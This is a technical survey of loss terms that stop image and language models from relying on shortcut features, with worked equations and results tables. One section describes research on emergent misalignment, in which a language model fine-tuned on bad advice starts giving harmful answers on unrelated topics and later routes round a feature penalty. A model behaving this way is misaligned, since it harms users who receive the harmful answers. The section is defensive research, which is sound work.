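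$$\mathrm{tr}\big(G_R\,S_L\,G_B\,S_L\big), \qquad S_L=\big(\mathbb{I}+\tfrac{1}{m}G_L\big)^{-1}$$

Each matrix $G$ holds the centred pairwise similarities among the $m$ examples, and $S_L$ shrinks the part of those similarities that the label explains. A third measure trains two small networks to find the functions of $R$ and $B$ that correlate most strongly once the label's effect is removed.

Mutual information can be infinite, which would cause enormous changes to the weights. Blunk and colleagues, who use these measures to encourage features as well as to discourage them, therefore map it to a score between 0 and 1:

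$$t(I)=\sqrt{1-e^{-2I}}$$

For two normally distributed variables and ordinary mutual information, this mapping gives the absolute value of their correlation. An information of 0.1 maps to 0.43, and 1 maps to 0.93. True mutual information is never negative, but estimates from small batches can be. Blunk and colleagues leave negative estimates unchanged, because setting them to a constant would remove the penalty's gradient there. At $I=3$, however, the mapping's slope is only about 0.0025, so the penalty does little to change a network that already depends almost entirely on the shortcut.

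To test the role of the label, Reimers and colleagues trained networks to tell crosses from squares. All the crosses in the training set were green and all the squares violet, while colour was random in the test set. They averaged each result over 100 runs.

| Measure | Accuracy, plain dependence penalised | Accuracy, dependence given the label penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 58.3% | 84.0% |
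| HSIC | 74.4% | 84.6% |
| Strongest correlation | 75.7% | 85.4% |

Without a penalty, accuracy was 81.9%. Penalising dependence without conditioning on the label made the networks worse, as the theorem suggests, while conditioning on the label gave a small gain. The gain was even smaller on real photographs of cats and dogs, where conditional HSIC improved on ordinary training by at most 1.8 percentage points at any level of bias.

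Conditioning on the label makes the penalty ineffective when the unwanted feature doesn't vary within any class. If every dog in the training set is light and every cat dark, the conditional dependence between fur colour and what the network computes is zero whatever the network does. In the photographs with this complete overlap, accuracy was 61.5% with the penalty and 62.7% without. The crosses and squares had the same overlap, but Reimers and colleagues had added random noise to the hues, and the penalty must have worked through that variation. They also point out that their theorem doesn't cover cases in which the unwanted feature affects the label. For example, an employer might want to predict absence from work without taking sex into account, even though pregnancy influences absence.

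A network can also show dependence on a feature it doesn't use. If large dogs tend to be darker than small ones, a network that uses size may show dependence on colour even when only dogs are compared, and the penalty would discourage it from using size.

### The gradient along a concept's direction

Another way to handle colour or brightness is to find a direction in a hidden layer that represents it, known as a concept activation vector. A researcher runs images with and without the concept through the network and compares the activations $a(x)$ at one layer. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, penalise how fast the output changes along this direction $h$:

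$$\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a \tilde{f}(a(x))\cdot h\big)^2$$

where $\tilde{f}$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer. This is the gradient penalty with a direction in place of the mask. It needs only a yes-or-no label for the concept on some images.

The penalty can miss a model's reliance on a concept if $h$ points in the wrong direction. The usual method trains a linear classifier to recognise the concept and uses its weights as $h$. Suppose a layer has two units. The first has activation $t+n$, where $t$ is 1 if the person in the photograph wears a collar and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is unrelated noise. The second has activation $n$. Adding a collar changes only the first unit, so the true direction is $(1,0)$. But the best classifier subtracts the second unit from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights point along $(1,-1)$. If the model outputs the sum of the two units, its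 gradient is $(1,1)$, which is perpendicular to $(1,-1)$, so the penalty is zero even though adding a collar changes the output by 1.

Dreyer and colleagues instead use the covariance between each unit and the concept label:

$$h=\sum_{x}\big(a(x)-\bar{a}\big)\big(t-\bar{t}\big)$$

In the example, this gives $(1,0)$, apart from sampling error. On VGG-16, they compared each direction with the average change in the activations when they added the concept to an image. The cosine similarity with this change was above 0.9 for the covariance direction and below 0.6 for the classifier directions. The covariance direction also led to the best corrections.

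They tested the penalty on four shortcuts: extra brightness in hand X-rays, a message hidden in the lowest bits of skin images, a timestamp on photographs, and collars in a set of celebrity portraits where people with blonde hair rarely wear them. The table gives VGG-16's accuracy on clean test images and then on images that contain the shortcut.

| Shortcut | Ordinary fine-tuning | Input-gradient penalty | Concept-direction penalty |
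|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 78.8% / 49.8% | 78.8% / 49.8% | 78.8% / 77.7% |
| Hidden message | 76.2% / 34.9% | 76.7% / 42.8% | 74.3% / 57.0% |
| Timestamp | 68.7% / 43.5% | 68.6% / 49.6% | 68.5% / 62.6% |
| Collar | 93.7% / 82.8% | 93.7% / 91.2% | 93.6% / 92.6% |

The brightness result is the clearest evidence for working with concepts. A mask for brightness has to cover the entire image, so the input-gradient penalty could not separate brightness from the bones. For the collar, which a mask can locate, the two penalties did about equally well. Performance on clean images dropped slightly for VGG-16 but more for some other networks, such as EfficientNet-B0, which lost 5.5 percentage points on the skin images and 4.6 on the portraits.

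The penalty lengthened training by about 20% for VGG-16, compared with 73% for the input-gradient penalty, because it differentiates through only the layers after $a$. It can also target a single class. Dreyer and colleagues made a network ignore timestamps when recognising a tench (a fish) without lowering its accuracy on classes such as digital clocks. To correct all classes at once, they randomly flip the sign of each class's output for each image before adding the outputs. This probably keeps the classes from cancelling each other out, as they can in the 2017 penalty.

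The method must freeze every layer up to the chosen one, or the direction would stop representing the concept during training. The frozen layers therefore still encode the shortcut, and only the later layers learn not to use it. If the concept shares its direction with useful features, a strong penalty suppresses those too.

**Learning the direction from another network.** A biased network may not have a clean direction for the concept at all. If every zero in the training set is red, its direction for "red" may partly mean "zero". Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, therefore take the direction from a teacher, a large network pretrained on many kinds of images. They train a small network to translate the teacher's activations into the student's, using only 50 to 150 concept images, and find the direction $v$ there. The penalty is the absolute cosine

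$$\big|\cos\big(\nabla L(a(x)),\,v\big)\big|$$

where $L$ is the loss. A cosine ignores length, so the network can't lower this penalty by shrinking its whole gradient. It can, however, lower it by increasing its sensitivity to other things.

Replacing the classification loss inside the cosine with the squared distance between an image's activations and the cluster centres of its class raised accuracy on the coloured digits from 30.9% to 41.8%. The gradient of that distance at the same layer is twice the activations' offset from the average of those centres, so the penalty acts on how activations vary within a class and no longer directly on how the concept affects the output.

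On these digits, whose colours are inverted in testing, the concept penalty reached 27.0% accuracy with a direction from the student itself and 41.8% with one from the teacher. Adding the 2017 gradient penalty raised the latter to 50.9%, compared with 31% for contextual decomposition. The teacher must have learned the concept. When Gupta and colleagues used a small teacher trained only on grey digits, accuracy fell to 23.6%. On photographs where age was a shortcut for gender, the method raised accuracy from 56.9% to 63.0%.

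Gupta and colleagues also report that the networks became less sensitive to the concepts, but their score is hard to interpret, so the accuracy figures are better evidence. The score is the share of images whose gradient points towards the concept, and Dreyer and colleagues treat 0.5 as neutral. The unpenalised colour network scored 0.52, near neutral, although it plainly relied on colour. After training with the penalty, it scored 0.21.

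### Concepts inside language models

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on other tasks. For example, a model trained to give bad financial advice may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The unwanted feature here is a general disposition, so no mask over the training text could mark it.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, add a loss term against it. They work with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of more than 60,000 features. They choose the features to penalise in three steps:

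1. They fine-tune one copy of the model until it is misaligned, and find the features whose average activation differs most from the original model's on 44 test prompts.
2. They add each candidate's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it causes misalignment, and push the misaligned model the opposite way to see whether that repairs it.
3. They rank the features that pass by how strongly they change behaviour before the text becomes incoherent.

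They then fine-tune a fresh copy with the penalty

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max\big(0,\,z_k-z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\max\big(0,\,z_k^{\text{base}}-z_k\big)^2\Big]$$

where $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. $K^+$ contains the features that rose with misalignment and $K^-$ those that fell. If a feature in $K^+$ has an activation of 0.4 in the original model, a rise to 0.9 costs 0.25 and a fall to 0.2 costs nothing. The penalty limits how active a feature becomes, as TAP does, and doesn't measure how much the output depends on it. But the second selection step gives direct evidence that the features influence behaviour.

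The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 5,900 training examples per domain. Features found with financial advice also worked in other domains, including bad legal advice and insecure code. At a high λ, emergent misalignment fell by 93% when averaged over six domains. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. Other language models judged the answers. The test is demanding because the model has to learn one harmful behaviour, giving bad advice, without generalising it.

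Several related methods intervene during fine-tuning without penalizing a chosen concept. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions from the hidden activations while the model trains. Preventative steering, described by Chen and colleagues the same year, instead adds the direction of an unwanted trait to the activations during training, so that training pushes the weights less in that direction, and stops adding it afterwards.

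| Method | What it does during training | Loss term? | Targets a chosen concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOCK-EM | Penalises growth of selected internal features | Yes | Yes |
| KL regularisation | Penalises outputs that drift from the original model's | Yes | No |
| Feature-space penalty | Penalises any drift in the hidden activations | Yes | No |
| Concept ablation | Removes a direction from the activations | No | Yes |
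| Preventative steering | Adds a direction to the activations | No | Yes |
| Inoculation prompting | Adds the unwanted trait to the system prompt | No | Yes |

Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that their method gives a better trade-off between safety and performance than KL regularisation, preventative steering or inoculation prompting. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that such interventions can make it harder for the model to learn the narrow task. It also cites evidence that once KL regularisation is removed, misalignment spreads again after a little more training.

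When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued fine-tuning with BLOCK-EM for much longer, misalignment returned even though the penalty was still in place. Their evidence suggests that the model had begun to use other features or layers to produce it. The two-feature linear model similarly relies on a copy of the shortcut when the mask misses it. A hidden layer with tens of thousands of features probably contains many partial copies. Widening the penalty to more features and layers restored only part of the penalty's effect.

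## Rewarding the use of wanted features

A penalty on a shortcut doesn't specify what the network should use instead, so the network may switch to an unmasked copy of the shortcut. A loss could reward the use of core features without anyone having to list every shortcut. But this reward may have no upper limit, whereas a penalty can't reduce a feature's use below zero. The two-feature linear model shows how serious this problem is.

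### A reward without a limit

In that model, the core feature $x_1$ has noise variance 1 and the shortcut $x_2$ has noise variance 0.25. Subtracting $\lambda w_1^2$ from the task loss rewards the use of the core feature:

$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + (1 - \lambda)\, w_1^2 + 0.25\, w_2^2$$

The reward has the same effect as setting the core feature's noise variance to 1 − λ. With λ = 0.5, setting both derivatives to zero gives $w_1 = 0.286$ and $w_2 = 0.571$. In-distribution error rises only from 0.167 to 0.184, and the error with a broken shortcut falls from 1.278 to 1.

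Whether a solution exists depends on the matrix of second derivatives:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 - 2\lambda & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The loss has a minimum only if it curves upwards in every direction, which requires its Hessian to have a positive determinant. The determinant is $2.5(4 - 2\lambda) - 4 = 6 - 5\lambda$, so there is no minimum once λ reaches 1.2. With a penalty on $w_2$ instead, the determinant is $6 + 8\lambda$, which is positive at every penalty strength, so the loss always has a minimum.

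When λ exceeds 1.2, the model can lower the loss without limit by raising $w_1$ and cancelling most of the effect with a negative $w_2$. For example, with λ = 2, the weights 100 and −80 give a task error of 11,961 and a reward of 20,000, for a total loss of −8,039. Doubling both weights lowers the total loss to −32,079.

| λ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Error, in-distribution | Error, shortcut broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
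| 0 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 1.278 |
| 0.5 | 0.286 | 0.571 | 0.184 | 1.000 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1.1 | 2.000 | −0.800 | 4.200 | 5.800 |
| 1.19 | 20.000 | −15.200 | 472 | 1,050 |

The model becomes useless well before the minimum disappears. At λ = 1, it copies the core feature as if that feature had no noise, which is no more accurate than always predicting 0. When the shortcut is broken, the lowest error the reward can reach is 0.643, near λ = 0.89, while fully suppressing the shortcut gives 0.5. Even when the penalty is too strong, its in-distribution error never exceeds 0.5.

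Subtracting $\lambda |w_1|$ instead always leaves a minimum here, because squared error eventually grows faster than the reward. But $w_1$ grows with λ, reaching 4.33 at λ = 10. A classifier's loss may have no minimum, because cross-entropy grows at most in proportion to the logits, and a large enough reward can outweigh it.

Penalising the distance from a target, as in $\lambda(w_1 - 0.5)^2$, removes the problem but requires knowing the right target. Ross and colleagues avoided rewards for this reason.

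### Encouraging and discouraging in one loss

Blunk and colleagues tried rewards anyway. Their motivating example is skin cancer, where doctors have an established checklist of features and existing networks use only some of them. Their loss has a set $D$ of features to discourage and a set $E$ to encourage:

$$\mathcal{L}'(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\left(\sum_{i \in D} \lVert c_i \rVert - \sum_{i \in E} \lVert c_i \rVert\right)$$

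Here $c_i$ measures the influence of feature $i$ on the output. The two measures compared were contextual decomposition, which grows with the size of the output, and the mutual information between the feature and the output given the true target, mapped to a score that can't exceed 1.

They tested rewards on their regression task with nine redundant inputs. Each example starts from six independent random numbers, and the target is a weighted sum of them. The nine inputs come from multiplying the six numbers by six columns of a random 9×9 orthogonal matrix. They made nine datasets, with 1,400 training examples each, and either encouraged or discouraged use of the first three inputs. The table gives the average squared error on test data.

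| λ | Encouraging, contextual decomposition | Encouraging, dependence score | Discouraging, dependence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.01 | 45.5 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 9.4 million | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 52 million | 0.413 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 55 million | 1.753 | 0.911 |
| 1,000,000 | 58 million | 1.873 | 0.957 |

With contextual decomposition, larger outputs could increase the reward, and the network's outputs became enormous even at λ = 0.01. The loss has no lower limit, so the error probably levels off above 50 million because training stopped after 90 passes through the data.

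The dependence score doesn't change when the outputs grow, and three encouraged features can lower the loss by at most 3λ. This prevents the explosion, but a large λ still makes the network ignore the target. An error of 1.873 is about what a network would get by always predicting zero, because the target's variance averages about 2 in data generated this way.

Another drawback of using this score as a reward is that a network can only increase it by making errors that vary with the encouraged features. If a network predicts perfectly, its output equals the target, so once the target is known, no feature carries any further information about the output. The score is then zero for every feature, including the ones the network uses. Mutual information doesn't depend on the scale of the errors, so they can be very small, which may be why the test error at λ = 1 was only 0.005.

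Blunk and colleagues scored each input's influence as in the two-feature model, by replacing the input with random noise and comparing the rise in squared error with the rise at λ = 0. They judged the steering generally successful but very sensitive to λ. When the outputs explode, however, a high influence score is poor evidence that the network favours an input, because making its outputs 1,000 times larger can raise its influence scores about a million times without changing which inputs it favours.

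They tested encouragement only on these artificial data, and never together with discouragement. Their second experiment, on Colored MNIST, used only discouragement. The task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest, but a quarter of the labels are wrong. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in training and 50% of the time in testing. The best rule for the training distribution uses colour alone, because when colour and digit shape suggest different labels, colour is more likely to be right.

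Discouraging colour with conditional HSIC, which compares similarities between examples, raised test accuracy from 0.58 to 0.70. That is a large part of the possible gain, because a network that uses only shape can reach at most 0.75 when some labels are wrong. For conditional mutual information, the paper has "we do observe such a clear increase", but a "not" is probably missing after "do". Blunk and colleagues give no accuracy for this measure, and then report that "even" this version appeared to stop the network from memorising training examples.

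### Rewarding a share of the attribution

Another way to limit a reward is to apply it to the share of the attribution that falls on the wanted features instead of the amount. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared four losses for doing this with images. In its notation, the mask $M$ marks what the network should use, and is 1 inside the boxes people drew around the objects and 0 elsewhere. $A$ is the attribution map for one class, and $A^+$ is the same map with negative values set to zero. A hat means the map has been divided by its largest absolute value. Each sum runs over the $P$ pixels $p$ of an image.

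The **L1 loss** compares the positive attributions with the mask, so its lowest value requires an evenly filled box and nothing outside:

$$\frac{1}{P}\sum_p \big|M_p - \hat{A}^+_p\big|$$

The **per-pixel cross-entropy loss** rewards high attributions inside the box and ignores the rest of the image:

$$-\frac{1}{\sum_p M_p}\sum_p M_p \log \hat{A}^+_p$$

**RRR\*** is the 2017 penalty of Ross and colleagues, applied to any normalised attribution. It counts only what lies outside the box:

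$$\sum_p (1 - M_p)\,\hat{A}_p^2$$

The **Energy loss** is minus the share of the positive attribution that lies inside the box:

$$-\frac{\sum_p M_p A^+_p}{\sum_p A^+_p}$$

The first three losses can't go below 0, and the Energy loss can't go below −1. Multiplying a whole map by a constant leaves all four unchanged, so a network can't reduce them by making its outputs larger or smaller.

An example image has four pixels, the first two inside the box, with attributions of 4, 2, 2 and −1. Dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.25. The L1 loss is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.25. The cross-entropy loss is −(log 1 + log 0.5)/2 = 0.35, and RRR\* is 0.25 + 0.0625 = 0.31. The Energy loss is −6/8 = −0.75. The table shows how the losses change when the map changes.

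| Inside the box / outside | L1 | Per-pixel cross-entropy | RRR\* | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 / 2, −1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.75 |
| 4, 2 / 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0.35 | 0 | −1 |
| 4, 4 / 2, −1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.80 |
| 4, 0 / 0, 0 | 0.25 | infinite | 0 | −1 |

Clearing the background does not change the cross-entropy loss, which is already at its minimum when the box is evenly filled. The last map puts all the attribution on one pixel inside the box. RRR\* and the Energy loss are then at their minimum, but the L1 loss is as high as for the first map. Because a box around an object usually includes some background, the L1 and cross-entropy losses push the network to use that background too.

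RRR\* has no explicit reward for attribution inside the box, but dividing by the maximum creates one. Raising the first pixel of the first map from 4 to 8 reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.08, even though nothing outside the box changes. The Energy loss responds unequally to attribution inside and outside the box. On the first map, removing a little attribution from the third pixel lowers the loss three times as much as adding the same amount inside the box.

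Only RRR\* counts the fourth pixel, whose attribution is negative. Under the other three losses, a network could use the background as evidence against a class at no cost, for example by treating land as evidence against "waterbird". *Attri-Net* (2024), a medical image classifier whose attribution maps are part of how it makes its decisions, closes this gap with a version of the Energy loss that uses absolute values:

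$$1 - \frac{\sum_p M_p |A_p|}{\sum_p |A_p|}$$

For the first map, this is 1 − 6/9 = 0.33, and clearing the fourth pixel lowers it to 0.25.

### Results on everyday photographs

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image networks on VOC and COCO, two photograph collections whose images often show several kinds of object. To save time, they guided the attribution for only one randomly chosen class per image at each step. They compared ordinary networks, a variant whose integrated gradients take a single backward pass to compute, and B-cos networks. A B-cos network multiplies each input value by a weight that depends on the image and sums the results to get each output, so the terms of that sum serve as its attributions.

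They scored the maps by the share of positive attribution inside the box and by the overlap between the box and the brightest part of the map. The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between share and classification performance (F1), and the L1 loss generally gave the best trade-off between overlap and F1. These results are expected, because the Energy loss is the share with its sign reversed, and the L1 loss rewards maps that fill the box.

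A fairer test used precise object outlines that the networks had not seen in training. For every type of network, a larger share of the positive attribution inside the boxes fell on the objects themselves with the Energy loss than with the L1 loss. The Energy loss was also much more robust when the researchers enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%.

The type of network also mattered. With guidance at the input layer on VOC, a B-cos network put 71.7% of its positive attribution inside the boxes, with an F1 score of 79.4%. The highest share for an ordinary network was 55.8%, with an F1 score of 69.0%. At the last layer, guidance improved the maps of every type of network. Guiding a B-cos network at a middle layer gave similar maps at the input and made training 1.7 times as fast.

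Some networks improved on both measures, with one gaining 7.2 percentage points in attribution inside the box and 1.4 points in F1. But more attribution inside the box usually came with a lower F1. Rao and colleagues point out that the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, so the context that guidance discourages is still useful for classifying them.

*"Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations" - A Reproducibility Study* (Sauter, Miletić et al., 2024) confirmed the advantage of the Energy loss on COCO, with one run per setting. RRR\* did worse than in the original study, either failing to improve the placement of the attributions or improving it while lowering F1. Training with per-pixel cross-entropy failed because the loss became undefined. The logarithm may be the cause, since a pixel with negative attribution inside the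 box has $\hat{A}^+ = 0$, and log 0 is infinite.

Sauter and colleagues also found that the share of attribution inside the box rises with the size of the box (a correlation of 0.82), so a high share is less impressive for a large object. Dividing the share by the square root of the box's area before using it in the loss gave a higher F1 but a lower share inside the box. They also asked people to identify objects in six images, first cropped and then whole. Of the 99 answers that people changed after seeing the context, 80% went from wrong to right. The images were chosen to show that context can help, so this doesn't indicate how often it does.

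Two papers show a similar pattern in medicine and manufacturing. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) rewards attribution inside annotated regions of medical images. This made the attributions much better placed in all four networks tested, but had mixed effects on classification. In one network, the attributions reached slightly fewer of the annotated boxes at some settings. This can happen when a loss rewards the total attribution inside the boxes, however it is divided among them. In *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026), masks of manufacturing defects significantly improved localisation on new images in four of eight settings with convolutional networks. The loss had no effect on one of the network types.

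### Birds on the wrong background

Better-placed attributions show plausibility, but Rao and colleagues also tested accuracy under a distribution shift. In Waterbirds-100, every training image shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, while the test images mix birds and backgrounds evenly. They used bounding boxes for only 1% of the training images. The table gives accuracy on the two combinations missing from training and on the whole test set.

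| Network and guided layer | Loss | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | None | 37.2% | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| B-cos, input | Energy | 40.4% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| B-cos, input | L1 | 37.0% | 51.1% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary | None | 39.6% | 53.7% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary, input | Energy | 42.4% | 47.9% | 71.2% |
| Ordinary, input | L1 | 46.1% | 51.1% | 73.1% |
| Ordinary, last | Energy | 56.1% | 60.7% | 78.1% |
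| Ordinary, last | L1 | 57.1% | 55.4% | 77.8% |

Rao and colleagues report waterbirds on land as the worst group, and on that group the Energy loss raises the B-cos network's accuracy from 43.4% to 56.1%. But the network does worse on landbirds on water, so its true worst-group accuracy rises only from 37.2% to 40.4% with the Energy loss, and not at all with the L1 loss. The strongest result is for the ordinary network guided at its last layer, whose worst-group accuracy rose from 39.6% to 56.1% with the Energy loss. Results varied considerably between runs, and the standard deviation for the ordinary network's 56.1% was 7 points.

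The network whose attribution maps looked best on VOC improved less on the bird images than an ordinary network guided at its last layer. Guiding the ordinary network at the input lowered its accuracy on waterbirds on land, perhaps because its input attributions are too noisy to be a good training signal.

The researchers also had the networks classify the background instead, with the mask covering everything outside the box. Overall accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.6% for the B-cos network with the Energy loss, but fell from 78.1% to 75.1% for the ordinary network guided at the input. In the reproduction by Sauter and colleagues, the Energy loss raised the B-cos network's accuracy on waterbirds on land from 40.5% to 55.0%, close to the original result.

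### Effects on other features

Rewarding one feature also changes how much a model uses the others. In the two-feature model with the reward, $w_2$ always equals $0.8(1 - w_1)$, so the shortcut loses weight as the core feature gains it. Other features can gain weight along with the rewarded one. Suppose the model has a third input, $x_3 = e_1 + e_3$, where $e_1$ is the noise in the core feature and $e_3$ is independent noise of variance 1. This input carries no information about the target by itself, but the model can subtract it to remove some of the core feature's noise, and the best weight is always $w_3 = -w_1/2$. A reward of strength 0.25 on $w_1$ alone raises $w_1$ from 0.286 to 0.444, lowers $w_2$ from 0.571 to 0.444, and increases the magnitude of $w_3$, which goes from −0.143 to −0.222.

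In October 2026, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, reported a similar effect in networks that learn without labels. They studied joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), in which an encoder compresses each observation into a few numbers and a predictor uses them to predict the numbers for the next observation. Which features the encoder keeps depends on how well they predict one another. Under idealised assumptions, the researchers prove that training selects, from the sets of features $S$ that fit the available capacity, the one with the greatest

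$$I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

where $Y_t(S)$ holds the features' values at time $t$ and $I$ is mutual information. A feature that is itself unpredictable can still be worth keeping if it helps to predict others in the set. A traffic light that changes at random, for example, helps to predict whether a cyclist will stop.

The experiment used sequences of collages, each made of four images, A to D. Images A and B often copied each other from one frame to the next, as did C and D, but neither pair helped predict the other pair. The encoder could output only three numbers, too few to represent all four images well. Levy and colleagues then added a loss term that rewarded the encoder for keeping enough information to reconstruct a coarse version of C.

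At the highest reward strength, small classifiers could recognise D from the encoder's output almost as accurately as C, even though nothing rewarded D directly. In some settings, recognition of A and B got worse. The encoder represented C and D better than A and B at every tested rate of copying from C to D and at three strengths of the JEPA's own regulariser, though with only one training run per setting. At high copying rates, it did so even without the reward. The effect didn't grow steadily with the strength of the reward.

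Feeding C directly to the predictor had less consistent effects over three runs per setting. It strengthened D when C was copied to D at least 75% of the time, and weakened it at 60%. At the highest copying rates, the encoder represented C less well, possibly because the predictor already received it. A became easier to recognise, while B usually became harder. The theory doesn't explain this difference because it treats A and B as a pair.

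## Training against changes to irrelevant features

The loss terms so far depend on an estimate of how much the network uses a feature, and the estimate can be wrong. A more direct approach is to change the marked inputs during training and require the same answer. In 2023, Heo and colleagues tested this with techniques from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network fail. Their loss adds a second task loss, computed on an altered copy of each example:

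$$\sum_n \left\{ \ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty \le \kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n), y_n\big) \right\}$$

Only the masked inputs change, each by at most κ. The maximum is taken over these changes, so the second term uses the one that raises the loss the most, and α sets that term's weight. A network can satisfy a gradient penalty by becoming insensitive to every input, but doing so would not minimize this loss, because the second term also requires the correct label.

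A more drastic version shows the network only the foreground. Of the individual methods Dembinsky and colleagues compared, this gave the clearest gains against pasted patches and strongly correlated backgrounds.

### Noise, search and intervals

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so Heo and colleagues compared three substitutes.

The simplest method adds random noise to the masked inputs. At each training step, the program draws $K$ sets of normally distributed noise, adds each set to the masked inputs separately and averages the $K$ losses. Each draw requires one extra forward and backward pass. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) trained networks this way with a single draw. In a linear model, the noise acts as a ridge penalty on the weights of the masked inputs.

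Worst-case search looks for a damaging change to each example:

1. Compute the derivative of the loss with respect to the masked inputs.
2. Move each masked input a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any input that has moved by more than κ.
4. Repeat seven times in all, then train on the result.

The search may miss the worst change, so a network that withstands the changes it finds may still fail on others.

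Interval bounds avoid the search. The program replaces each masked input with the range from $x - \kappa$ to $x + \kappa$ and works out the range of values that every unit could take. With a layer's weights split into a positive part $W_+$ and a negative part $W_-$, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives the new lower and upper limits as

$$l' = W_+\, l + W_-\, u, \qquad u' = W_+\, u + W_-\, l$$

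plus any constant term, which is the same for both. At the output, the loss uses the lowest possible logit for the correct class and the highest possible logit for every other class. If the network still gets the right answer, no change within κ can make it fail on that example.

The computed ranges are usually too wide. Suppose the core feature $c$ is 1 and the shortcut $s$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Two hidden units compute $\max(0, c+s)$ and $\max(0, c-s)$, and the output is their sum, which is always 2. But the first unit ranges from 1 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so the rule gives a range of 1 to 3 for the sum, because it ignores that one unit falls whenever the other rises. These errors grow with depth, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes. Heo and colleagues recommend intervals only for networks of fewer than four layers, although they also used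 them on a network with seven.

On skin images, training took 2.2 times as long as ordinary training with interval bounds, 2.3 times with the gradient penalty, and 4.9 times with worst-case search. Adding the gradient penalty raised the multiples to 3.5 for intervals and 7.0 for search. By these figures, intervals are about twice as fast as search, although the paper's text describes them as ten times faster.

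### What a zero gradient guarantees

Heo and colleagues use a Gaussian process to argue that gradient penalties need a very smooth model. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. Its length scale sets how far an input must move before the output can change much, so a long length scale means a smooth function. The model has two inputs, and the second is the shortcut.

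In their first theorem, they assume that the derivative with respect to the shortcut is exactly zero at every training point. They then prove a lower bound on how much the output changes when the shortcut moves. The bound is proportional to the average of one over the squared length scale, so it is close to zero only if the length scales are very long. A separate, longer length scale for the shortcut would solve the problem, but they point out that ordinary regularisers for deep networks smooth the response to every feature.

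The printed inequality doesn't fully support their argument. It sets a lower limit on a signed change, and reversing the sign of every training label reverses that change, so the limit can't be positive in general. But a simpler argument leads to a similar conclusion. If the slope is zero at a training point and the curvature never exceeds $M$, moving the shortcut by δ changes the output by at most $M\delta^2/2$. To guarantee a change below 0.1 when the shortcut moves by 1, $M$ must be below 0.2.

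A second theorem covers training on altered inputs. It gives an upper limit on the change in the output, proportional to $C$, the greatest distance along the shortcut's axis between any possible input and the nearest input on which training has made the loss small. If the altered inputs cover the shortcut's range well, $C$ is small, so the model doesn't have to be smooth. In the paper's two-dimensional example, interval training straightened the decision boundary without the strong weight decay that the gradient penalty needed.

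Later evidence suggests that interval training can also depend on smoothing. When Ghitu and colleagues varied the weight decay on Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of both the gradient penalty and interval training dropped quickly as weight decay moved away from its tuned value. Changing the share of training images with masks made almost no difference. They suspect that many earlier results were either mostly due to weight decay or not achievable without it.

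### When many inputs are irrelevant

Random noise works poorly when many inputs carry the same shortcut. In the linear example of Heo and colleagues, with $D$ irrelevant inputs and a core feature of noise variance $1/K$, adding noise of variance $v$ to each irrelevant input gives the core feature a weight of

$$w_{\text{core}} = \frac{K}{K + D/v}$$

The published formula, $K/(K+D)$, assumes a noise variance of $v = 1$ and leaves out the loss on the unaltered examples. With $K = 10$, the core feature's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1 as the number of irrelevant inputs, $D$, rises from 10 to 90. Including the loss on unaltered examples with equal weight is equivalent to halving $v$ and lowers these weights to 0.33 and 0.05. Keeping the weight at 0.5 with 90 irrelevant inputs requires $v = 9$ under the published formula, or $v = 18$ with the unaltered examples included.

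Heo and colleagues present this as a weakness of all three substitutes, but their proof covers only noise. Suppose $D$ irrelevant inputs share a total weight of 1 equally. Independent noise with standard deviation 1 moves the output by about $1/\sqrt{D}$, which is 0.32 for 10 inputs and 0.11 for 90. The worst change of size 1 per input shifts all the inputs in the same direction and moves the output by 1, however many there are. Search and intervals find this change exactly in a linear model, but in a deep network search may miss it and intervals may overestimate its effect.

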